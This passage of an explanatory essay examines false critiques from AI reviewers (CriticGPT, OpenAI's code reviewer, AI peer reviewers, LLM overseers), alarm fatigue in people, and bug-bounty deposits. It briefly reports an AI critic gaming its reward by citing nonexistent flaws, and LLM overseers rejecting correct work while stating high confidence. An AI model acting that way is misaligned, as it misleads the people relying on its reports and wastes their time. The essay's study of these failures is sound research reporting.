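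The researchers asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, and then to judge other people's critiques of those summaries. Critics with AI help found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, and those without it 27%. The writers considered 71% of the critiques valid when the critics had AI help and 73% when they didn't, so precision barely fell.

With help, though, the number of critiques per summary rose from about 0.62 valid and 0.23 invalid to about 0.96 valid and 0.39 invalid, based on the published averages. An adjudicator would have had about 59% more critiques to judge. In the experiment as a whole, minor critiques increased the most.

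When McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT to review code in 2024, someone had to rate the critic's comments, and paid contractors may struggle to tell whether an obscure claim about a program is true. The researchers therefore had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had just caught it in a review. Contractors were also supposed to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

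The contractor then compared several sets of comments on the altered code. For each set, they rated from 1 to 7 whether it identified the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, and whether it contained any nitpicks or any fake problems. They also rated its conciseness and overall quality. Contractors agreed much more about the planted bug than about nitpicks, so how often CriticGPT finds planted bugs is better established than how often it nitpicks.

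A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write comments that this model scored highly. They then added a search. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted piece of code, and the search forces it to start a new quotation whether or not it would have stopped. The search samples four continuations, keeps the two with the highest scores and extends each of them in the same way. Four rounds produce 28 candidate reviews (4 + 8 + 8 + 8), and the search picks the one with the highest value of

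reward-model score + k × number of quoted passages.

A larger k favours longer reviews, which catch more bugs but also contain more nitpicks and invented problems. The researchers could therefore trade precision for recall without retraining the critic. They did not know which setting was best, because finding out would have meant collecting separate training data for each one.

On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to those of an unaided person 63% of the time, but CriticGPT nitpicked and invented problems much more often than people did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them produced reviews with fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own, but more than those of people working alone. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and rarely added new ones, so much of the improvement probably came from filtering.

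This kind of filtering takes time and skill. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each review. The filtering is also imperfect. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people sometimes made mistakes after seeing an invented problem.

In one sample review, CriticGPT flagged two problems in a short encryption program: it discarded the tag that reveals tampering, and it imported a software library under the wrong one of two names. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is a hallucination, but they don't mark which. The first is easy to confirm because the code visibly throws the tag away. The second is therefore more likely to be the hallucination, but to be sure, a reader has to find out how the library's developers distribute it.

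The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a person had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. Whenever it objected to an answer, a second person reviewed both the answer and the objection. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without AI help, a second person rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. CriticGPT exposed many real flaws that people had missed, but about three-quarters of its objections were false, minor or unconvincing to the reviewer.

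### Why critics report too much

The simplest cause of false reports is an instruction to list everything. When Trębacz and colleagues told GPT-5 to report every possible issue in a code change, its reports had high recall and low precision. Asking only for serious bugs that the developer would surely fix raised precision and lowered recall.

Even a request to explain and correct flaws can make a model report more flaws that are not there. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five language models short programs and asked whether each met a written requirement. In one version, the models answered only yes or no. In another, a model that answered no also had to explain the problem and supply corrected code. The longer prompt made the models reject more correct programs. Jin and Chen suggest that asking for explanations and corrections biases models towards finding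 fault.

Training can have a similar effect. Most of CriticGPT's training examples contained a planted bug, so it rarely saw code with nothing to find. But its training also reduced nitpicks and invented problems compared with ChatGPT, because contractors were instructed to prefer accurate, concise reviews. Rewarding critiques doesn't have to encourage false ones if whoever gives the reward notices them. If nobody checks the stated reasons, a critic can invent them without losing any reward. The developers of DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for mathematical proofs, found that a critic could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low mark while citing flaws that didn't exist.

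Critics also raise false alarms when they see too little of the code. In a test by Trębacz and colleagues, GPT-5 found many important problems when it could read only the changed lines, but it also raised many false alarms. For example, a new function that never checks whether a date is missing looks like a bug to a critic that can't see that every other part of the program checks the date first. When GPT-5 could read the whole codebase and run programs, it raised fewer false alarms and caught more critical issues, though it still had to guess what the developer intended.

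Using more critics may not help if they share the same misunderstanding. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents all endorsed a claimed flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, even though some had been assigned to argue against it. The flaw would have let attackers decrypt messages by observing how the program reacted to malformed ones. A single practical test showed that it did not exist.

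### When the critic is right and the label is wrong

Researchers need to know which work is sound to count false critiques, and they are sometimes wrong about that. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated Jin and Chen's experiment in November with six newer models. The table shows how often models rejected programs labelled correct, which is their false-alarm rate if the labels are right.

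| Models and labels | Yes or no only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, disputed labels investigated | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The first two rows use the same programs and scoring, so most of the drop between them probably comes from better models, although the settings also changed. The last two rows add Java versions of some programs and show how much the results depend on the labels. One of the original test collections defined its checks but never ran them. After Farrag removed the programs that failed stronger tests, 79 of the 424 still labeled "correct" turned out to be defective.

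One of these programs was supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 5 it returned 4, but 4 factorial is 24, which is not divisible by 5. The example in the task description contained the same mistake, so the program passed its tests. A critic that rejected this program would have been right, but the benchmark would have recorded a false alarm.

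The lowest figures may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected. They also depend on what counts as a flaw. In 29 of the programs, the only defect appeared at a numeric limit, for example with extremely large numbers. If those programs count as correct, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%.

The models caught about 99% of buggy programs with either prompt, but the longer one also gave developers proposed fixes. When a model correctly rejected a buggy program, its fix passed the tests 93% of the time. Of the 121 fixes proposed for sound programs, 35 broke the program or failed to run. Acting on a false critique can therefore do more harm than wasting time, as with the curl patch that would have introduced a vulnerability.

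Even at these rates, false rejections can make up a large share of all rejections, because sound programs usually outnumber buggy ones. If ten in a hundred programs are buggy, the longer prompt produces about 9.9 correct rejections and 5.3 false ones, a precision of 65%. If only two in a hundred are buggy, as in the earlier example of 1,000 functions, precision falls to about 26%. The test also used short, self-contained functions with written requirements, which are easier to review than a change to a large program.

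### A code reviewer that people use every day

By December 2025, OpenAI's AI reviewer was checking every proposed change to the company's own code and more than 100,000 changes a day for outside users. Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall to make its comments more precise, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They judged this trade-off with the expected-value formula described earlier.

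Trębacz and colleagues accept an over-sensitive checker in training, where no person has to read its objections. A false alarm there only lowers one score among many, but if the checker misses a bug, the model is rewarded for faulty work and may learn to repeat it. Over-sensitivity can still do harm in training, since a model that learns to satisfy such a checker may start writing overcautious code. The checker can also receive extra information about the task during training, so it relies less on guesses about what the code was for. The team therefore treats the reviewer that people see as a separate training task.

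Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure was 53% for comments on changes written by people and 46% for changes written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. These figures don't measure the reviewer's precision, because a developer may ignore a correct comment. Trębacz said in a talk that she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and learned only after an hour's investigation that it was right. If she had moved on sooner, those comments would have counted as failures. The team also hired very experienced engineers to evaluate the comments, and even they found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain.

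A change to the code doesn't prove that the comment was right, either. A developer may accept a harmless suggestion because that is quicker than working out whether it is needed, especially when Codex can make the edit. The 52.7% figure is therefore compatible with very different levels of precision. If a tenth of the changes were unnecessary and a third of the ignored comments were correct, the reviewer's precision would be 63%. If 40% of the changes were unnecessary and every ignored comment was wrong, it would be 32%.

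Over 80% of users' reactions to comments were positive, which suggests that many people find the reviewer useful. But that figure leaves out people who read a comment without reacting.

### AI reviews of scientific papers

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (November 2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues tested twelve AI systems that review scientific papers. They made four copies of each of 30 recent papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They left one copy unchanged and added up to four errors to each of the others: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in how the paper described a cited source, and one of a more general kind. The 357 errors ranged from subtle to blatant.

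The table gives the share of planted errors that some of the systems found. The short prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the long one was 978 lines.

| System | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical (the researchers' own system) | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
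| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| OpenReviewer-8B, a small specialised model | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The researchers used the unaltered copies to count false critiques. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the critiques were clearly false. Skepthical had one of the lowest shares, at 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. With the long prompt, the three general-purpose models did worse in machine learning, where 11.5% to 22.7% of their critiques were false.

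Zubeldia and colleagues use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of critiques that are false, whereas the false-alarm rate used so far is the share of sound work that is wrongly flagged. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 made 131 critiques of the 15 machine-learning papers, and 12 of them (9%) were false. But if each false critique concerned a different paper, 12 of the 15 authors would have had to refute one.

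Critiques of mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general critiques. Mathematical critiques made up half of all false critiques in both fields. The precision of the claims may explain part of the gap. Software can show that an equation is correct, but it is hard to show that a vague complaint about a paper's method is clearly false. A critic that avoids specific claims could therefore look more accurate while being less useful.

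Language models also did most of the judging. The researchers compared the verdicts with a human's for only one paper, and only on whether a system had found the planted errors. They checked the mathematical critiques with Skepthical's own mathematics module, so a mistake in that module could have gone unnoticed when they scored their system. The test measured only whether a critique was false, not whether a true one was worth the author's time. Skepthical made about seven critiques per unaltered paper, and nobody knows how many would have changed anything.

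*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, in which the organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers. The system produced all the reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each. One person spending ten minutes on each review would need about 3,800 hours to read them all.

In 5,834 survey responses, authors, reviewers and conference officials rated human and AI reviews on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The table shows the largest difference in favour of the AI reviews and the three differences in favour of the human reviews.

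| Statement about the review | Difference between AI and human reviews, in points |
|---|---|
| It identified technical errors | 0.67 higher for AI |
| It overemphasised minor issues | 0.38 higher for AI |
| It contained technical errors | 0.22 higher for AI |
| It made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 higher for AI |

Participants thought the AI reviews were better at finding errors but also more likely to contain errors of their own. About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. In written comments, people complained about nitpicking and reviews so long that they created extra work.

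The survey measures opinions, and nobody verified the individual critiques. Authors may call a critique minor to avoid dealing with it, or praise one that is wrong but sounds expert. People with strong views about AI reviews may also have been more likely to respond. Even so, the complaint about minor issues fits the earlier findings. The system checked its own draft for unsupported claims, but a true and trivial remark would pass.

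### Accuracy and willingness to object

A critic can catch more flaws because it has become better at telling flawed work from sound work, or simply because it objects more readily. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, mixes the two together. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals, separates them. Let H be the share of flawed items the critic rejects and F the share of sound items it rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and larger shares become positive. Then

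ability to discriminate: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold for objecting: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

A higher d′ means the critic tells the two kinds of work apart better. A lower c means it objects on less evidence. If H and F both rise, c falls, but d′ may stay the same.

In September, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used these measures in *Beyond Accuracy* to study five language models acting as overseers, which accept or reject another model's work. The overseers judged restaurant recommendations that had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Half the recommendations were correct, and each of the others broke exactly one requirement. For each incorrect recommendation, the overseer had a customer review that exposed the violation.

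In some trials, the researchers showed the overseer only the first model's recommendation. In others, they also showed the same overseer a detailed record of how the model had supposedly checked each requirement in turn. The overseer was less trusting when it saw this record.

| | No record | Detailed record |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed recommendations accepted | 1.4% | 0% |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 39% | 60% |
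| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| d′ | 2.42 | 2.66 |
| c | −0.94 | −1.59 |

The overseers became much more willing to object, but not clearly better or worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. The small rise in d′ means little, because d′ has no finite value when a critic catches every flaw, so the researchers had to apply a standard correction. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer record gives an overseer more claims to verify, and that some overseers reject whatever they can't confirm.

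For 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the overseers would miss 7 flaws and raise 195 false alarms without the record. With it, they would miss none and raise 300 false alarms. The record prevents 7 misses but adds 105 false alarms, which raises the total number of mistakes from 202 to 300. It is worth using only if a missed flaw is more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

That ratio assumes that half of all work is flawed. The next table applies the same error rates to other base rates.

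| Flawed items per 1,000 | Extra flaws caught | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7 | 105 | 15 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 189 | 135 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 206 | 735 |

If a person needs half an hour to clear each false alarm, catching one more flaw takes seven and a half hours in the first row and about 368 hours in the last row. These figures are rough because the 1.4% miss rate corresponds to only about four missed flaws in the whole experiment, and a couple more or fewer would change the ratios a lot.

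The models behind these averages also differed widely. The most elaborate record added a claim to have rechecked one requirement. With that record, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next rejected 96% of correct recommendations, up from 58% with no record. For two versions of Claude Opus, the rate rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. All five models now have successors, and the study can't establish which feature of a model makes it less susceptible.

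The customer reviews in these trials did not identify the restaurant they described, so an overseer told to verify every claim had some reason to refuse. In about 60% of the false alarms, the overseer cited this problem. When the researchers labelled each review with its restaurant, that complaint disappeared and Qwen3-Next's false-alarm rate with the most elaborate record fell from 96% to 65%. For Qwen3-Next and two of the other models, false alarms still rose as the record became more detailed.

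The overseers also stated how confident they were in each verdict, but Qwen3-Next's stated confidence would have been almost no help to a person deciding which objections to check. It averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

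## What repeated false alarms do to human judgement

A false critique takes time to reject, and it may also affect how people judge the next one. An adjudicator who has just rejected nine critiques may barely read the tenth, or accept it because she is tired of checking. The table separates four effects that are easy to confuse because they all make verdicts less accurate.

| Effect | How it comes about | What we would observe |
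|---|---|---|
| Dismissing true critiques | The adjudicator learns that the critic is usually wrong and stops looking | After a run of false critiques, people reject more serious ones or answer them later |
| Accepting false critiques | Confident technical prose passes for knowledge | People accept a false claim more often when it is better written |
| Judging by surface signs | Tone, length or traces of AI writing stand in for a check | Verdicts change with the wording although the claim stays the same |
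| Deciding in batches | One rule for a whole group saves time | Long runs of identical verdicts, with little time spent on each |

### Alarms in the laboratory

Most of the evidence on people dismissing true warnings comes from studies of alarms, and psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. In early experiments, Shlomo Breznitz threatened participants with a shock and gave them three successive warnings of it. Most of those who protected themselves did so at the first warning, so they would already have made the effort if the shock never came.

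Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested 256 people in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. Participants did arithmetic while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. When a red light came on, they had five seconds to send the container back or let it pass. In every group, the system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of sound ones. Only the proportion of faulty containers differed between groups, so the share of alarms that were correct was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Participants earned two points for a correct decision and lost two for either returning a sound container or passing a faulty one.

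The table shows what people did in the four experiments when only one alarm in ten was true.

| Participants in the experiment | Could they check an alarm? | Other tasks | Usual response at 10% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | No | One | Ignored it |
| 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | One | Checked it |
| 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | One | Checked it |
| 60 | Yes | Two | Ignored it |

In the first experiment, 16 of the 35 people whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less ended up ignoring more than nine alarms in ten, which was sensible given the scoring. At a precision of 30%, someone who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time. Some participants at that precision acted on only some of their alarms, 47% on average. If they picked at random, they were right only 51% of the time.

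When people could check, the cry-wolf effect almost vanished. Participants in the second experiment made the right decision on 98% of alarms at 10% precision but only 82% at 70%, because they often trusted the more precise alarms without checking. Checking took time, however, and in groups whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less, people completed 19% less arithmetic than their counterparts who couldn't check.

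Nearly doubling the time per check made little difference, but an extra task brought back the cry-wolf effect. Even then, people checked most often when precision was 30%. This suggests low precision does the most damage when adjudicators also have too much else to do.

An alarm that often goes off falsely can be worse than no alarm. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students tracked a target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. They had to report when its value left a stated range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. Eight students worked without an alarm. Another eight had one that caught all 40 failures but also went off falsely 32 times, a precision of 56%. The students with this alarm took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alarm, while the unaided students reported the same failures in 0.9 seconds. The students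 with the alarm were also worse at telling failures from normal readings (a d′ of 2.04 against 3.03), and they were worse at tracking the target even while the alarm was silent.

These students knew in advance that the alarm would make mistakes, and they could read the gauge themselves. Yet they agreed with 35% of the false alarms (about eleven per student) and rejected only 7% of the true ones (about three per student). When nothing was wrong and the alarm stayed silent, they reported a failure only 8% of the time. So the false alarms caused errors as well as slowing the students down. The group was small, and each student had only eight trials with no failure and no alarm.

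### Reminders in clinics

In medicine, the usual term is alert fatigue. Clinicians' computers remind them that a patient is due for a vaccine, for example, or warn them that two drugs interact. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. The paper distinguishes two possible causes of alert fatigue. Clinicians may get too many messages to sort the useful from the useless, or they may grow used to a particular message until it loses its effect.

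To test both, Ancker and colleagues examined the records of 112 clinicians at health centres in and around New York, who received nearly 1.3 million reminders in three and a half years. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference. New reminders generally did not lose their effect over time. Of the six that the researchers could follow, only the one for flu vaccination declined after an early peak, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by then.

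A drop of 30% per reminder is steep enough that extra reminders reduce the total number clinicians accept. A clinician who gets six reminders per visit is only 34% (0.7³) as likely to accept each one as a clinician who gets three, and so accepts 31% fewer in total despite getting twice as many. This assumes that the reminders themselves cause the drop, which records of ordinary practice can't prove.

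Ancker and colleagues also could not tell justified overrides from mistakes. They cite a smaller study in which experts judged whether overrides of drug-interaction alerts were justified. The only factor associated with wrong overrides was the number of unimportant alerts that arrived at the same time. This finding is more relevant here because it concerns warnings that deserved attention. Other studies they cite conflict. A well-known review found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden. In another study, the response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

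More recent reviews tend to report harm. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, of which 30 found negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Some staff ignored alarms or switched them off. Someone who has given up on a system may no longer feel tired of it, and a survey that measured only fatigue would record that as a good result. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

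### Tools that developers stopped using

Static-analysis tools examine program code without running it and warn about likely mistakes. These warnings resemble critiques more than a red light does, because each identifies a line and a problem that the developer can inspect. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes three failed attempts to get Google engineers to use one such tool, FindBugs.

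In 2006, Google began putting the tool's nightly findings on a web page, but few engineers visited it. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers set aside a week to review the tool's warnings. They reviewed 3,954, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Many of the warnings were true but too unimportant to fix. Google then posted the warnings as comments on proposed code changes, but so many seemed useless that developers lost confidence in the tool. Partly for that reason, Google dropped this system in 2011.

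The company now calls a warning an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no useful action on it, even if the flaw is real. This measure predicts well whether developers will keep using a tool, but it doesn't separate false warnings from true ones that developers don't understand. For example, one checker warned about functions called with too many arguments. About once a week, a developer complained that the count was wrong, and every time the checker was right. The developers had overlooked that the function they were calling accepts only one kind of placeholder. The complaints stopped after the team added this to the message. The developers had been dismissing correct warnings because the message explained them badly, so better precision would not have helped.

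A checker that comments on proposed changes at Google must now keep effective false positives below 10%. If too many people click "Not useful", the team switches it off until its developers improve it. In early 2018, reviewers used this system to request more than 5,000 fixes a day, and there were about 250 clicks on "Not useful". Timing also matters. TechBeacon describes a team whose developers fixed over 70% of reported bugs once the same analysis appeared during code review.

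Some projects keep using such tools. *How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?* examines five, including Linux and Firefox, that had used the commercial tool Coverity for at least five years. But the study included only projects that were still using the tool, so it can't show how many others stopped.

### Why air-traffic controllers kept responding

Air-traffic controllers get an alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of these alerts in the centres that guide aircraft between airports were nuisances. That high rate makes the centres a good place to check whether false alarms always wear people down.

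In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for effects of false alarms on controllers in the records of 495 alerts. Of these, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. They had often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded. Wickens, Rice and colleagues also report, in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), that aircraft came too close no more often at facilities with more false alerts.

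This is probably largely because controllers can easily check the alerts. They watch the same aircraft on their screens, so they often have an opinion before the alert arrives. The exceptions fit this explanation. When a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the system to warn them but were less inclined to act when it did.

The consequences of a miss must matter too, since ignoring a true alert could lead to a collision. Even in the laboratory, where participants lost two points for either kind of mistake, they were much more willing to act on an alarm that was 90% likely to be true than to ignore one that was 90% likely to be false. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may see ignoring a warning as the worse mistake.

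The effect of training is harder to isolate. Controllers are highly trained, but so are the doctors who override nearly all drug alerts. In the New York records, nurse practitioners were over four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug alert, possibly because they had studied less pharmacology. Expertise also gives people the confidence to reject true warnings, though it may help them reject false ones.

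The controllers' alerts were also true more than half the time. By contrast, *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system in which 313 of 315 conflict alerts over eleven months were false. Two true alerts were too few to measure whether controllers there had stopped responding to real ones.

curl's maintainers resemble the controllers in some ways. Most of the reports they receive are not vulnerabilities, yet they quickly recognised the dangerous one in September 2026. They are experts, they know what a miss could cost, and they can check. But a check takes them hours rather than a glance at a screen, and in the laboratory it was extra work that brought the cry-wolf effect back.

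### From alarms to written arguments

The cry-wolf effect should be weaker for critiques than for warning lights, provided someone has time to read the critiques. An operator can judge a red light only by the alarm's record, because it comes with no explanation. A critique includes where the claimed flaw is and why it is a flaw, so the adjudicator can assess both regardless of how often the critic has been wrong.

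Two differences work in the other direction. Checking an alarm in the laboratory took seconds and always gave the right answer, whereas checking a critique can take a day and still leave doubt. An argument can also mislead in ways that a light can't. The percentages from alarm studies therefore don't carry over to critiques, but the importance of spare time probably does, because clinicians and programmers ignored written warnings that they could have inspected.

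Alarm studies are least useful for predicting how often people accept false critiques that sound expert. Naito cites research showing that people tend to believe text that is easy to process, and that explanations have often failed to correct automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine. So a fluent explanation might well make a false critique more dangerous.

The experiments on AI critics offer similar but inconclusive evidence. CriticGPT's invented problems sometimes led people into mistakes, but judges in the exam experiment were more accurate when they had human-written critiques. Neither study shows how often a false critique turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. To measure that, researchers would have to show people sound work with and without a false critique and compare how many reject it.

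Surface signs can also make people doubt a critique. Naito cites experiments in which people judged a text less accurate when it was labelled AI-generated, whether or not it was true. At curl, this prejudice would now count against true and false reports alike. It would also be hard to apply, since people are only modestly good at recognising AI-written text.

Urgent wording is another such sign. Fallon (2004), in *Combating Cry Wolf*, found that people responded more appropriately to verbal alarms they perceived as urgent, which partly offset the cry-wolf effect. Alarm designers can save urgent wording for real emergencies, but a critic who earns more for a severe flaw has an incentive to use it in every report. If critics do this, the wording no longer helps anyone sort the reports.

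### Review that continues in name only

Deciding in batches is sometimes reasonable. Once the New York clinicians had overridden a drug alert, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient that year. This may have been correct if nothing about the patient had changed, but the figure would be much the same if nobody had read the repeats. Other batch decisions are made openly, so everyone knows that nobody is looking, as when Google switches off a noisy checker or curl refuses all reports for July.

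It is worse if adjudicators keep issuing individual verdicts without really examining the critiques. Naito argues that review becomes nominal in this way when reviewers remain accountable for mistakes and have limited time, anyone can submit with little effort, and submissions keep exceeding what reviewers can handle. The flaws they find are then a poor guide to the ones they miss.

Suppose 1,000 critiques arrive each month, 50 of them are serious, and the adjudicators recognise 80% of those. They act on 40 and wrongly dismiss 10. If the volume doubles, with 100 serious critiques, and the hurried adjudicators recognise only 40% of them, they still act on 40 but wrongly dismiss 60. The monthly count of confirmed flaws stays the same, although the adjudicators dismiss six times as many serious critiques.

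Peer review may be an example. According to research that Naito cites, about one in twenty papers accepted at the NeurIPS and USENIX Security conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. Reviewers may never have considered it their job to look up references, so this doesn't prove that they skimmed the rest of the paper. But it does show that their approval doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked a particular detail.

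Review can also be ineffective when the reviewer is careful. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the rejected action, from an effective gate, where the rejection changes what can happen next. An organisation can test for this by submitting a change that its reviewers should reject and checking whether it still goes through.

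The organisation can test for inattentive adjudicators in a similar way, by mixing in some critiques that it already knows to be serious and counting how many the adjudicators dismiss. These test critiques have to look like ordinary ones. Judging them takes time away from real critiques, so an overloaded team can use only a few.

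## Making the critic carry more of the burden of proof

An adjudicator often does work that the critic could have done before submitting the claim. A project can try to shift that work back by demanding more evidence with each claim, or by penalizing critics whose claims are wrong. Both methods will also turn away some people who have found real flaws.

### Why critics don't check their own claims

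Most bug bounties pay only for confirmed flaws. That protects a project's budget but not its time, and Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016) explain why in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*. In their model, a reporter finds n possible flaws in t hours, and a share p of them are real. The reporter can then spend v hours checking them, throws away any that prove false, and submits the rest, checked or not. If each confirmed flaw earns a reward R and an hour of the reporter's time is worth W, the reporter gains

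R × p × n − W × (t + v).

In this formula, time spent checking only lowers the reporter's net gain. Checking removes false reports but adds no true ones, so the reporter does best by not checking at all (v = 0). Raising the reward makes people search longer and send more reports, both true and false.

The researchers compare three rules that could change this. The first is to accept reports only from people whose accuracy meets some minimum. Suppose the minimum is 50% and a reporter has 100 candidate flaws, 20 of them real. The reporter then has to check 75 candidates, which confirms 15 flaws and eliminates 60 false claims. The 15 confirmed flaws and the 25 unchecked candidates make 40 reports, 20 of them right. The second rule is to limit how many reports each person may send in a given period. The third is to pay a higher reward but deduct something for each invalid report.

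The table shows how much each rule, at its best setting, increases the organisation's net benefit compared with adjusting the reward alone.

| Rule | All reporters equally good at checking | Some reporters worse at checking |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on reports | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

The percentages depend on invented inputs, so the ranking is more informative than the numbers. Deductions do best with a mixed group because each person can check as much as is worthwhile for them, whereas a minimum accuracy requirement holds everyone to the same standard. A limit on reports is the riskiest rule, since a badly chosen limit can leave the organisation worse off than no rule. If rewards are low, any of the three may drive people away.

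### What a deposit deters

A project can't deduct anything from a stranger who has earned nothing yet, but it can ask for a deposit. Suppose a report has a chance p of being right. If it is right, the reporter gets the deposit back and earns R. If it is wrong, the reporter loses the deposit D. Someone who cares only about money will not submit it if

pR < (1 − p)D, which is the same as p < D / (R + D).

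According to Brockmeier, curl's bounty paid from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. The next table gives the lowest chance of being right at which a report would have been worth sending.

| Deposit | Reward of $500 | Reward of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1% | 0.05% |
| $100 | 17% | 1% |

Even a $5 deposit makes a big difference to the cheapest reports. It raises the share of claims that must be right for the critic in the earlier example, who produced claims for 9 cents each, to break even from one in 5,600 to about one in 100. The project's checking cost per real flaw then falls from about $200,000 to about $3,600. But a $5 deposit would do little for curl now, because about 15% of its reports in 2026 were confirmed. Deterring a report with a 15% chance of earning $500 would take a deposit of about $88.

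A deposit also gives critics a reason to check. If a check costs the critic k and always gives the right answer, checking first and submitting only true claims earns pR − k on average. Submitting without checking earns pR − (1 − p)D. Checking first earns more if k is less than (1 − p)D, which is $4.25 for a $5 deposit and a 15% chance of being right. That may cover another run of an AI model, though not an hour of a skilled person's time. Cheap AI could therefore make small deposits more effective, provided that the model's check is reliable.

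The cryptocurrency project Decred has tried a deposit of this size. According to *Program Delays* (2026), by April the project was receiving ten times as many reports as a year earlier and had a backlog of seven to ten days. Its developers still thought the valid reports were worth the trouble. Five weeks later they suspended the bounty programme, and *Bounty Program Hiatus* (2026) describes reports that were getting longer and worse. Decred reopened the programme on 14 July with a $5 deposit, payable in its own currency. It promises to refund the deposit for every valid vulnerability and says it may do so for rejected reports made in good faith (*Bounty Program Resumes*, 2026). The developers also tightened other rules during the break, so if reports have improved since, it would be hard to tell how much the deposit contributed.

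Refunding deposits for honest mistakes is kind, but it weakens the deterrent. If 80% of people who are wrong get their money back, a $100 deposit works like a $20 one, and a reporter seeking a $500 reward breaks even with about a 4% chance of being right, down from 17%. The adjudicator must decide whether the reporter was honest, as well as whether the claim is true and important. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Bram Cohen proposes a deposit of about $100 with generous refunds, but would replace it with a plain fee if people argued too much about who was honest. His company has spent a lot of engineering time on bad reports. He points out that reports with a 1% chance of being right used to be rare, because thinking up a possible attack took far more work than checking one.

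### Who gets the money, and who can't afford to pay

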